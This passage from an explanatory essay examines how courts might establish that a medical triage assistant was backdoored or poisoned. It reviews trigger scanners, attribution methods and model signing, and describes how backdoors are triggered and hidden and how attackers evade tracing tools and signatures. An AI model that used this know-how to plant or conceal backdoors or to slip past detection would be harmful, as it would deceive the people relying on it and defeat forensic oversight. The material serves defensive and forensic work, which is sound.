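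The theorem also doesn't make a hidden backdoor a likely explanation of the patient's harm. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an undetectable backdoor must respond only to inputs that almost never occur naturally, because otherwise ordinary testing would expose it. A patient honestly describing symptoms would almost never produce a valid signature by accident. Someone with the key would have had to change what the assistant read, perhaps by placing signed text in one of C's documents. If C's logs are complete and contain no such text, they are strong evidence against a cryptographic backdoor, although a cruder one that responds to an everyday phrase remains possible. The court may therefore learn more from C's logs than from inspecting the weights.

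The theorem also gives some support to a company that says it did not know. The attacker in the theorem is whoever trains the model, so the excuse is strongest for the company that received the model from them. That would be B, or A if a contractor or a dishonest employee ran the training. If an outsider poisoned A's data, A could still have missed the backdoor, but it could not claim that detection was mathematically impossible. Goldwasser and colleagues thought poisoning would probably not meet their definition.

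A developer can answer an accusation of fraud by showing that it sincerely did not know about the backdoor, but a negligence claim depends on what a careful developer would have done, such as restricting who could write to the weights. In product liability, the developer may have a separate defence if nobody could have known about the backdoor at the time.

The theorem also implies that a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor and deny it. The denial becomes harder to sustain if a triggered input turns up in the logs. With the signature construction, only someone holding the key could have made that input, so suspicion falls on the trainer and anyone who might have obtained the key. With the cosine network, anyone who had seen one earlier triggered input could have made it. An honest A can't clear itself with a clean scan and would need records of how it trained the model.

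### How scanners for language models work

Most backdoors that researchers plant in language models are not cryptographic, so a scanner has some chance of finding them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example in which a model answers questions about capital cities correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer. After poisoning, the model agrees with the suggestion whenever the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". A successful backdoor of this kind works on nearly 100 per cent of triggered questions and leaves accuracy on the others unchanged at about 88 per cent.

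An investigator who doesn't know the phrase can't try them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 30 trillion possible sequences of just three. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that narrows the search. The team included Siva Kumar, the lead author of the 2018 legal analysis. The scanner needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or of the harmful behaviour. It works in four steps:

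1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. Poisoned models often reproduce memorised training examples this way, and the poisoned examples appear more readily than the clean ones.
2. It collects the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It places pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and measures the effect. A real trigger tends to make the model process it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes more predictable and differs sharply from the normal reply.
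4. It ranks the candidates by how strongly they show these signs.

A candidate trigger doesn't have to match the real one exactly to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

Matsuoka reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models, or 88 per cent, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a small sample of clean models, and even if the true false-alarm rate were 20 per cent, the scanner would raise no false alarms on 13 of them about one time in 18. The team also planted the backdoors itself, so the detection rate may not hold against an attacker who knows how the scanner works.

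Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that its detection method works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. The method works less well on open-ended behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and may miss some kinds of backdoor. A backdoor that made the clinic's assistant understate urgency would be among the harder ones to detect, because the assistant's wording would change with each patient's symptoms.

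Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled freely from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. This tested the idea that poisoned models leak their triggers, but it used simpler sampling than Microsoft does and did not test Microsoft's full scanner.

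In the clinic case, the investigator at least knows what the harmful reply was. Qin, Hua and colleagues also started from a known harmful action and tried to work back to a trigger based on meaning. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A wider benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, included a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably recovered the backdoor. The searches often found jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards without a planted trigger. An expert who finds a strange phrase that makes the clinic's assistant give dangerous advice may therefore have found a weakness that nobody planted. Even in a model known to be poisoned, the phrase may not be the attacker's, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical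 Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also set off the harmful behaviour.

Looking inside the model doesn't settle the question either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models with triggers that switch the output to another language. It compared the ten components most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. Depending on the model, three to six components were in both groups. The backdoor had reused components with an ordinary function, so an expert can't count on finding a separate part that only an attacker could have added.

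*LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal signals that separated prompts with known triggers from other prompts almost perfectly, but switching off the signals that detected the trigger often did not stop the behaviour. An expert who presented such a signal in court might therefore show where the model registers the trigger but not what caused the harmful reply.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

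The American research programme described in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* began by trying to detect backdoors and later put more emphasis on making them harmless. Some methods try to do this without first establishing that a backdoor exists.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is sometimes possible to neutralise a backdoor with a mathematical guarantee, even if the backdoor is undetectable and the user has no access to the weights. As a simplified example, suppose the correct answer f(x) is known to satisfy f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x). Instead of asking the model about x, the user picks a random r, asks about x + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. With suitable arithmetic, each question looks completely random on its own, so a trigger hidden in x never reaches the model. If the model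 is wrong on 1 per cent of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time, and repeating the process with new random numbers reduces the error.

The guarantee depends on a known mathematical structure in the correct answers. Nobody has such a rule for how urgently a patient needs care.

Smoothing can cancel the effect of small changes an attacker makes to an input. The user adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in a 2022 paper that this works if the noise is large compared with the attacker's change. However, an attacker who knows the noise level can defeat it with a larger change, and adding more noise makes the answers to unaltered inputs worse. The method also suits images better than text, since a word can't change by a tiny amount.

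Further training is also an unreliable way to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to protect any network from it by running three copies and taking a majority vote. A small change to any one weight can affect only one copy, so it never changes the outcome of the vote. Because training adjusts weights according to how small changes affect the output, it leaves them as they were. An inspector could spot the three copies, but subtler backdoors can also be hard to remove. Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened theirs in some classifiers and not in others. Eggen and colleagues tried pruning, adding noise and limiting the size of the weights, but nothing removed their backdoor without making the model unusable.

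If B had applied a removal method before selling the assistant, that would be evidence that B took care. But it would not show whether A's model had contained a backdoor, so it would help little in deciding whether A was at fault.

### The DeepSeek-R1 code tests

A model can also respond harmfully to particular words without anyone having planned it. Microsoft notes that innocent failures in building a model can produce behaviour resembling a backdoor. The best-documented possible case involves DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

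CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the American security company's tests on the published weights, so any filters in DeepSeek's own app could not affect the results. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 versions of a background instruction. In one version, they told the model that it was writing code for an industrial control system based in Tibet, details that had no bearing on the task. They sent each of the 6,050 prompts five times, which produced 30,250 answers per model. Another language model scored the security of the code. A person checked 85 of the answers and found that this automated judge had identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

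With no added words in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases. For the control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time. In some of these cases, its written reasoning contained a full plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. Because the researchers had run the model without outside filters, they concluded that the refusals came from the model's weights.

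The evidence of an effect is reasonably good but has limits. Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so the figure for Tibet represents 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. With 121 versions, a few gaps of that size could arise by chance, and CrowdStrike does not report a correction for this. But the affected subjects are ones the Chinese authorities treat as sensitive, and chance would be unlikely to produce that pattern. If the automated judge made mistakes equally often with and without the political words, those mistakes would tend to hide a real difference. They could create a false one only if the words themselves influenced the judge.

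None of this establishes intent. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, and it considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests another explanation, which it did not test. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate certain groups with negative qualities, which could then have affected the code it wrote. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training a model on one narrow task makes it behave badly on others.

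The effect is also weaker than that of a typical planted backdoor. The "Quartz ledger:" trigger worked nearly every time, whereas the reference to Tibet affected roughly one additional answer in twelve. That fits a side effect better, though an attacker who wanted to avoid notice might choose a weak effect on purpose. Matsuoka distinguishes evidence that a released model behaves dangerously from evidence that someone maliciously made it do so, and the CrowdStrike tests provide only the first kind.

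Who is responsible depends on the cause. DeepSeek could blame an attacker if an outsider had planted the behaviour, but if it came from DeepSeek's own training, there was no tampering and the company would be responsible whether or not it foresaw the result. The same would apply to A if the clinic's assistant gave worse advice to patients who mentioned a particular place or religion. Repeating a question with and without that word could establish the pattern, but the training data would be better evidence of its origin. Examples that paired the word with bad medical advice would suggest poisoning, while their absence would make a side effect of A's training more likely.

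## Tracing a harmful output back to the data that caused it

If A and B kept their training data, an expert can search it for the examples that led the assistant to give bad advice. There is far too much text to read, so researchers have developed data attribution methods, which rank or filter the examples by their effect on one output. These methods estimate how the output would differ if the developer had left out a given example.

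The most direct way to test whether an example caused the harmful output is to remove it, retrain the model and repeat the patient's question. Testing each of 5,000 fine-tuning examples this way would take 5,000 training runs. Testing even one example from A's pre-training data could cost as much as the original training run.

### Influence functions

The influence function, which statisticians devised in the 1970s, estimates the answer without retraining. It measures how the output would change if training gave one example slightly more weight:

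I(q, z) = −∇B(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

- z is the training example under examination, and q is the question that led to the harmful reply.
- B(q) is a number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as how probable the model finds the harmful reply. ∇B(q) is its gradient, which lists how B changes with each weight. The raised T turns this list into a row, so that it can be multiplied by what follows.
- ℓ(z) is the model's error on z, and ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of that error.
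- H, the Hessian, is a table of how the gradient of the total training error changes as each weight changes. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pull of one example into the distance the weights would move before training settled again.

A positive result means giving the example more weight would increase B. Reversing the sign estimates the effect of removing the example.

Suppose a model has only one weight, w, and gives every patient the same urgency score, w, out of 10. It learns from four examples: three correct scores of 8 and a planted score of 0. The error on an example with score y is ½(w − y)², and the total error is smallest when w is the average, 6. Here H is 4, because each example adds 1. B is the score itself, so ∇B is 1. For the planted example, ∇ℓ is w − y, or 6, which gives:

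I = −1 × ¼ × 6 = −1.5

Removing the planted example should therefore raise the score by about 1.5.

| Example removed | Estimated new score | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The planted 0 | 7.5 | 8 |
| One of the correct 8s | 5.5 | 5.33 |

The formula correctly picks out the planted example as the most influential. Its estimates are slightly off because it assumes a tiny change in weight, and removing one example in four is a large change.

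The problems are more serious for large networks, where researchers have to approximate H. It has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with 7 billion weights would need about 49 billion billion entries. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) tried influence functions on a small image classifier with a planted backdoor. Fewer than 69 per cent of the examples the method flagged were poisoned (its precision), and it flagged fewer than 69 per cent of the poisoned examples (its recall). On a larger image collection, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

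Shan and colleagues think the underlying cause of the poor accuracy is that poisoned examples work as a group. If an attacker plants 300 documents when 250 would have been enough, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. A method that tests examples one at a time could therefore miss every poisoned document in a successful attack.

### Searching the training data

The method that Shan and colleagues designed instead removes examples in groups. It needs the model, all its training data and the exact input that went wrong, and it works in four steps:

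1. For each training example, it estimates how unlearning that example would change the weights in the model's last layer.
2. It sorts the examples into two clusters with different effects.
3. It makes the model unlearn one cluster, then repeats the attacker's input. If the attack works at least as well as before, the method clears that cluster.
4. It splits the remaining examples again, and stops when it can clear no more.

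They tested this on image and malware classifiers, with 1,000 misclassified inputs for each attack. Precision ranged from 98.4 to 99.8 per cent and recall from 96.8 to 99.9 per cent, and a search took between 2 minutes and about three and a half hours. They simulated attackers who knew about the method and tried to defeat it, but the most effective countermeasure reduced precision and recall by less than 4 per cent. The poisoned examples that the method missed in one attack had contributed little to the backdoor. Removing them lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08 per cent, compared with 1.02 per cent for the same number of randomly chosen poisoned examples.

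These were classifiers, and several of the attacks poisoned a tenth of the training data. For language models, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called representation gradient tracing. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns the text into lists of numbers called representations. For the harmful output and every training example, the method records the representation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises what the model has just read. It also records the gradient at the first token of the reply, which shows how the representation would have to change to make that reply more likely. The method joins the two into a signature and ranks the training examples by how closely their signatures match that of the harmful output.

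In the backdoor test, the researchers fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, 250 of which (5 per cent) they had poisoned. The poisoned examples began with the trigger "TY" and had replies with altered sentiment. Between 99.7 and 99.9 per cent of the 250 highest-ranked examples were poisoned. Recall was the same, since there were exactly 250 poisoned examples. Influence functions scored between 4 and 6 per cent, about the same as random guessing.

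In another test, closer to the clinic case, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples, 100 of which contained a factual error, such as the wrong chemical symbol for silver. Of the 100 examples the method ranked highest, 88 to 98 per cent contained the error, depending on the model and the error. The method could also highlight the individual words responsible. In a separate test on harmful training examples, it took 22 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20 hours for influence functions. On a model ten times the size, it took about 5 hours.

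An investigator in a real case would have a harder task. All the poisoned examples in the backdoor test shared one trigger, which may have made them easy to match. The researchers also knew how many there were. An investigator might not, and the ranking would produce a top 250 even if nobody had poisoned the data. None of the main experiments included an attacker who expected tracing.

B may not have kept its gradients or be able to recompute them. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this situation, called CodeTracer, for models that complete programmers' code. An attacker can poison these models so that they suggest insecure code. The investigator needs only the fine-tuning files and one bad suggestion. A separate language model first writes a "fingerprint" of the suggestion, describing what makes it unsafe and how someone might disguise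 the same flaw. A search then selects the 500 training files that contain the most similar code. Finally, the language model compares each file with the fingerprint to check whether it has the same unsafe logic.

The researchers hid 20 poisoned files (140 in one type of attack) among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3 per cent of the poisoned files, and tracing each bad suggestion took 47 seconds and cost $0.33. After the researchers removed the flagged files, the attacks succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 89 per cent before. The older method by Shan and colleagues missed between 17 and 89 per cent of the poisoned files in the same tests, so its success with classifiers did not carry over to code.

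CodeTracer also wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files. Gao and colleagues report this as a false positive rate of 0.00, which is correct to two decimal places because there were 80,000 clean files. But in the attacks with only 20 poisoned files to find, just 22 to 44 per cent of the flagged files were poisoned, compared with 72 to 83 per cent in the attack with 140. In most of the attacks, a flagged file was therefore more likely to be clean than poisoned, but a court that heard only the false positive rate might think it was almost certainly poisoned.

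The method looks for unsafe logic, so it could flag files from a programmer who had simply written bad code. It is reasonable for a human expert to examine the flagged files, but they are weak evidence against the people who wrote them.

Gao and colleagues also tested two attackers who knew how CodeTracer worked. One padded the malicious code with irrelevant code to hide it, and CodeTracer missed 5 per cent of the files. The other used comments to tell the language model to ignore the code next to them, and CodeTracer missed 2 per cent. Both tests used a single type of security flaw. Someone can still mislead CodeTracer by reporting an invented bad suggestion to direct suspicion at particular files, so Gao and colleagues recommend that a person review the reports first.

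All these experiments used classifiers or fine-tuning data. They offer some hope of finding poison in B's fine-tuning set if B kept the data, but they don't show that anyone could trace the clinic's bad advice to a few hundred web pages in A's pre-training data.

### Searching a retrieval store

A document in C's collection is easier to test than a training example, because an investigator can remove it and ask the question again without retraining the model. But a collection can contain millions of documents, which makes it hard to find the ones to test. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested its method, RAGOrigin, on collections of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts, with five planted texts for each question under attack.

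RAGOrigin ranks the whole collection by similarity to the question, then gives the model the texts in batches of five, starting with the most similar. It notes which batches reproduce the wrong answer and stops once half of those tested do not. This usually leaves a few dozen texts. Each gets three scores:

- how similar the retrieval software considers it to the question
- how well it helps a second language model predict the wording of the question
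- how probable it makes the wrong answer

The method puts the scores on a common scale, averages them and divides the texts into two groups. It labels the group with the higher average as poisoned.

Zhang and colleagues report that RAGOrigin was highly accurate across 15 attacks, including three designed to evade it, with few false positives or missed texts. It required negligible computation and does not need access to the model's weights. It improves on the group's earlier method, described in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). That method used a language model to pick out the poisoned texts, and it failed when an attacker disguised the connection between the text and the wrong answer.

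However, RAGOrigin assumes that there was an attack and that the person reporting it is honest. It divides texts into two groups, and one group will always score higher, even if none of the texts were poisoned. If C's collection contained an honest doctor's outdated guideline, the guideline would closely match the patient's question and make the wrong answer more probable, so RAGOrigin could well label it as poisoned.

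The search also has to cover the collection as it was when the patient asked the question. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes a method that uses the log of an answer to try to trace the error to the exact characters in a retrieved document. This could show a court which sentence caused the assistant's error, but only if C had kept the log.

### How the choice of behaviour changes the result

Two competent experts can search the same data and blame different examples. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen even when their calculations are exact, though researchers often attribute such disagreements to imprecise estimates. Exact results can differ because the experts may define an example's influence differently. Every method requires them to choose which behaviour to measure, what change to imagine making to the training example, and how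 the model would then be retrained or adjusted.

The choice of behaviour measure had a large effect in their backdoor experiment. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions so that a trigger produced a wrong answer in some contexts but was harmless in others. They then searched for the poisoned examples with TracIn, an established method that adds up each example's effect at several points during training. They changed only the measure of behaviour and kept the model, data and method the same. The ranking score in the table is close to 1 when the poisoned examples come first; a random order scored 0.105.

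| Behaviour measured | Ranking score | Poisoned share of the top 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Error averaged over the whole reply | 0.481 | 57 per cent |
| Error averaged over the explanation only | 0.104 | 12 per cent |
| The model's raw score for the chosen answer | 0.872 | 95 per cent |
| The chosen answer's lead over its nearest rival | 0.782 | 90 per cent |

This is probably because the answer is a small part of a long reply, so an average over every word mostly reflects the explanation. The figure for the whole reply also varied widely between training runs.

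Measuring the explanation can work better than measuring the answer. In another experiment, Li and colleagues paired correct answers with mismatched explanations in some training examples. A simpler method scored 0.596 at finding these examples when it measured the explanation, and 0.242 when it measured the answer's lead over its nearest rival.

In the clinic case, A's expert might measure the probability the assistant assigned to its whole reply. The highest-ranked examples might then be the ones B used to teach the assistant its tone and layout, which would point to B. The patient's expert might measure only how much more probable "wait at home" was than "go to hospital", and find that the highest-ranked examples were false medical text in A's data. Both calculations could be correct, but the second is more relevant because the advice to wait harmed the patient.

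Li and colleagues found that ranking training examples by the effect of removing them can give different results from ranking them by the effect of giving them extra weight. Removing an example and retraining the model is the natural choice for a court because it matches the legal test for factual cause. If removing one example has little effect, the expert can remove the whole suspect group.

Retraining the model without the top-ranked examples also gives the court a way to choose between two rankings. In the backdoor experiment, the trigger worked 80.9 per cent of the time at first, and about 5 per cent of the time after the researchers removed the top 10 per cent of examples in the best ranking and retrained the model. The model lost little accuracy on other questions. The experts for A and the patient could agree on a measure of the harmful advice, each remove the examples they blame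 from B's fine-tuning set, and compare the retrained models. If neither removal changed the advice, the cause might lie in A's pre-training data, where the same test would usually be too expensive.

### From the data to a person

Finding the data that caused the harm does not identify who supplied it, and identifying the supplier does not establish that they meant harm. The word "attribution" can obscure these distinctions because it has more than one meaning. In *data attribution*, it means connecting an output to training examples. *SoK*, a survey of machine learning governance by Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021), uses it to mean identifying the "principals" (people or organisations) responsible for a model's failure, and compares this to working out whether a state was behind a piece of malware. An expert who testifies that harm has been "attributed" should say whether they mean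 to a document or to a person.

An investigator needs records of where each example came from to trace the data to its supplier. Shan and colleagues note that their method can identify a source only when combined with such records, and that training data often passes through several layers of collectors, labellers and brokers. The search may lead to a weak point in this chain instead of a dishonest supplier. If someone broke into B's server after a contractor delivered clean examples, the poisoned ones could be in the contractor's folder. Signed records of each delivery would help rule this out. If the poison was a comment on a public web page, A's records might give the page's address but not the commenter's name.

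Some systems keep a closer link between the data and its supplier. In federated learning, several organisations, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each trains on its own records and shares only the resulting updates to the model. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from a misclassified input and looks for the participants who poisoned the model. It could lead an investigator to a particular hospital, but an outsider may have taken control of that hospital's computers and used them to send the poisoned updates.

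Intent is even harder to establish, because a false statement in the training data affects a model in the same way whether it is a lie or a mistake. Hundreds of unrelated documents that pair one odd phrase with the same bad advice suggest a plan, but a single wrong dosage in a guideline could easily be an accident. Any further evidence of intent has to come from sources outside the model, such as messages, payments or the history of the account that posted the text.

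How much the investigation must establish depends on the claim. To recover from the attacker for sabotage, the patient needs to identify the poisoned data and who planted it, and to prove that person's intent. To show that A's careless screening caused the loss, the patient needs to find the poisoned text in A's data and show that reasonable screening would have removed it, but does not need to know who wrote it. If A replies that an attacker's deliberate act should relieve it of liability, A needs evidence that the text was planted, even if nobody can identify who planted it.

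## Proving that weights and training data are what they are said to be

A and B can make tampering easier to prove by recording exactly what their models and data were on a given date, before anything goes wrong.

### Hashes and a copy that does not match

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same string, but changing a single weight produces a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to make another file with the same hash. Two companies can therefore check that they have the same 100-gigabyte model file by exchanging 64 characters, and computing the hash takes minutes on an ordinary computer.

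Suppose the clinic case left these records, with shortened hashes:

| Date | Event | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A finishes the model and publishes its hash | 7c1e |
| 12 March | Another customer downloads the model and checks it | 7c1e |
| 20 March | B downloads the model and records the hash of the file it received | e902 |
| 9 September | The patient receives the bad advice | |

B's file differs from the one A hashed, so the change happened between 3 and 20 March. The other customer's copy suggests that A's page was still supplying the original on 12 March, unless the attacker sent the altered file only to B. Investigators can concentrate on A's server logs and B's network records from 12 to 20 March.

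If B had recorded nothing on arrival and an expert had first hashed B's stored copy in October, the period would run from March to October and include nearly seven months in which the file was on B's own servers. B's record therefore helps B, but it also shows that B had both hashes in March and did not compare them.

A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because B may have downloaded a different version or converted the file to another format. If both files survive, an expert can compare them. Conversion usually changes numbers throughout the model, whereas an attacker may have edited only a few layers.

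The hash exposes changes that someone makes to the file after A computes it, unless they can also change the published hash. An attacker who controlled A's download page could replace both the file and the hash. Even if the published hash is secure, a match shows that the file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that it was ever the right file, as Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days*.

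### Signatures and public logs

A digital signature protects against a replaced hash. If A signs the original hash, an attacker who controls the download page but doesn't have A's secret key can't sign the altered file's hash as A.

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the configuration and the template that arranges a conversation before the model reads it. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard for signing these files together. The signer lists every file with its hash and then signs the list, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The list can include datasets. The signature is a separate file, so signing a model doesn't require repackaging it.

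Signing only the weights does not protect a model's templates and other supporting files, which developers often change after signing. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these files. In the clinic case, someone could leave A's weights alone and add a line to the template telling the assistant to play down chest pain. The hash of the weights would still match. Signing the complete bundle and checking it whenever the model runs would prevent this attack, but according to the paper, open model hubs, the websites where developers share models, rarely do this.

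A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed these files, but that person may be an attacker who stole the key from A. Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools, reduces this risk by replacing long-lived keys with temporary ones. *No, not RSA-2048*, by the software security company Chainguard, explains the process. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as an email address. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the account to a new key. The signer uses the key once and throws it away.

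People check signatures long after those ten minutes, so they need evidence of when the signer used the key. This can come from a trusted timestamp or from Rekor, Sigstore's public transparency log. Anyone can read the log, and its operator can't quietly rewrite it because later entries depend on hashes of earlier ones. If A logs its signature on 3 March, A can't produce a cleaner model after the patient's injury and pretend to have released it in March. The log also lets A notice signatures that an intruder makes in its name, if A checks it. The burden is small, though the signer's identity and the time of signing become public.

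Google (2023) expected signatures either to expose altered models or to lead directly to the malicious actor. In practice, a signature identifies an account, which the attacker may have stolen. Chainguard also found that Sigstore accepted a defective public key that made one fixed signature valid for every message. Because of how Sigstore handled timestamps, an attacker with one stolen login token could use this flaw to sign new files indefinitely. The maintainers fixed it on 22 November 2026, the day Chainguard reported it. An expert who relies on a Sigstore signature from before the fix should check it again with the corrected software.

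Signatures also depend on cryptography that may weaken before a case reaches court. In December 2026, American agencies said AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use" (Stone, 2026, *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*). The agencies named no algorithm and saw no immediate, widespread threat.

OMS stores its signatures in Sigstore's file format, but a company can sign with its own certificates or an ordinary key instead of using Sigstore's service. An OMS signature may therefore have no entry in Sigstore's public log, in which case a court would need other evidence of when it was made.

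Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs them just before publication, so the signature does not cover anything that happened during training. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signs each model during upload under the uploader's account and logs the event. IBM signs all versions of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, the most popular hub, but its instructions for checking signatures describe the feature as experimental. Hugging Face supported signed changes but had no stated policy on signing when *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined it. B might therefore find no signature on A's model, which alone would not be a sign of tampering.

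### When every hash matches

Suppose that someone planted false medical text in A's training data in January. A trains the model, hashes it, signs it and logs the signature on 3 March. B's copy of the model matches A's signature. B then signs its finished assistant, and C's copy of the assistant matches B's signature. Every check succeeds, but the assistant still gives the planted advice, because A's signature proves only that the poisoned model is the one A released.

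The matching hashes still help the court because they rule out a change between A and B. If we remove altered weights from the invented probabilities in the first section and scale up the others to total 100 per cent, ordinary error comes to 50 per cent, a hostile document to 31 and poisoned data to 19. The patient still has no explanation that is more likely than not.

In July 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, released a version of its AI coding assistant that contained an attacker's code. Programmers use the assistant, Amazon Q Developer, through an extension to their editing software. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the attacker used a build-system access token with inappropriate permissions to add malicious code to the extension's public source code. The release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0,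 which reached customers, but the code failed to run because of a syntax error. AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew the version and released a clean one.

AWS also published the SHA-256 hash of version 1.84.0, which included the attacker's code. A customer whose copy matched the hash had exactly what AWS had released, so comparing the copy with the official version could not have revealed the problem. That is a reason to investigate the company that made the release. The attacker changed the software around the model and not its weights, but an automatic process for releasing weights could fail in the same way.

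A record of how a company built a release can narrow the inquiry further. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of, for instance, the source code and automated process used to build a release. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition software. The first malicious releases came through the project's own release process and had valid attestations. The attacker uploaded later ones with a leaked token, and these had no attestations. This difference let investigators tell the two routes apart, although the attestations did not stop the attack.

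*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested what happens when data is corrupted before it is signed. One AI agent turned a user's request into a list of requirements, which the system signed and passed to other agents. Before the list was signed, the researchers injected a line that corrupted it. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the share of runs that ended in an unsafe action rose from 11.1 to 63.9 per cent. In all 23 unsafe runs, the corrupted list had a valid signature. The paper's remedy is to check the list before signing it, or to take the requirements only from an authenticated source. For A, the equivalent would be to check the training data before signing the model, which is much harder with billions of documents than with a short list.

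### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a system: the base model and its version, the datasets, and the software libraries and their licences. If C had one for the triage assistant, it would know that the assistant contained A's model. When A later discovered poisoned data, C could find out within minutes whether the problem affected its patients.

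Software can also use the list to block a model before deployment. The system described in *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) refused a correctly signed model because of its licence. A clinic could use a similar rule to reject any model whose training data has no recorded source.

The list itself proves only that someone made these statements. A signature and a logged date stop that person from changing the statements after an injury, but they don't reveal a dataset that the person left out. The main burden is keeping the list accurate each time a company changes a component. Anchore, which sells tracking tools, says in *Open source AI models* that most software bills of materials omit AI models. OMS has a place for information such as training data sources, but in 2025 Maruseac and colleagues described support for it as future work.

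### Why a list of web addresses is weaker than hashed content

A dataset's entry in a bill of materials is of little use if the dataset can change without the entry changing. Publishers release many large image datasets as lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. This way, the publisher doesn't have to store hundreds of terabytes and avoids some copyright and privacy problems. But the images at those addresses can change while the list, and therefore its hash, stays the same.

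Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how an attacker could tamper with training data by buying expired website names and supplying new images at the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two collections with at least 400 million entries. The researchers bought some expired names and, over six months, counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though the researchers sent back only error messages. In a separate simulation, they replaced 1,000 images in one of the collections and made the resulting model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. They searched two collections for signs that someone had already used the method and found none.

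The researchers propose that the collector publish a hash of each image when first downloading it. Developers who later download the image discard it if the hash differs. One large collection already had published hashes, but they covered only the addresses and captions, so they didn't protect the images. After the researchers warned the publishers, those of six collections added hashes of the image contents.

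Requiring files to match their original hashes can exclude much of a dataset. In a collection of 3.3 million images from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still had their original hash. A developer who enforced the hashes would lose two thirds of the collection. Because a website may alter a file just by resizing or compressing it, a failed match on an old web image is weak evidence of tampering.

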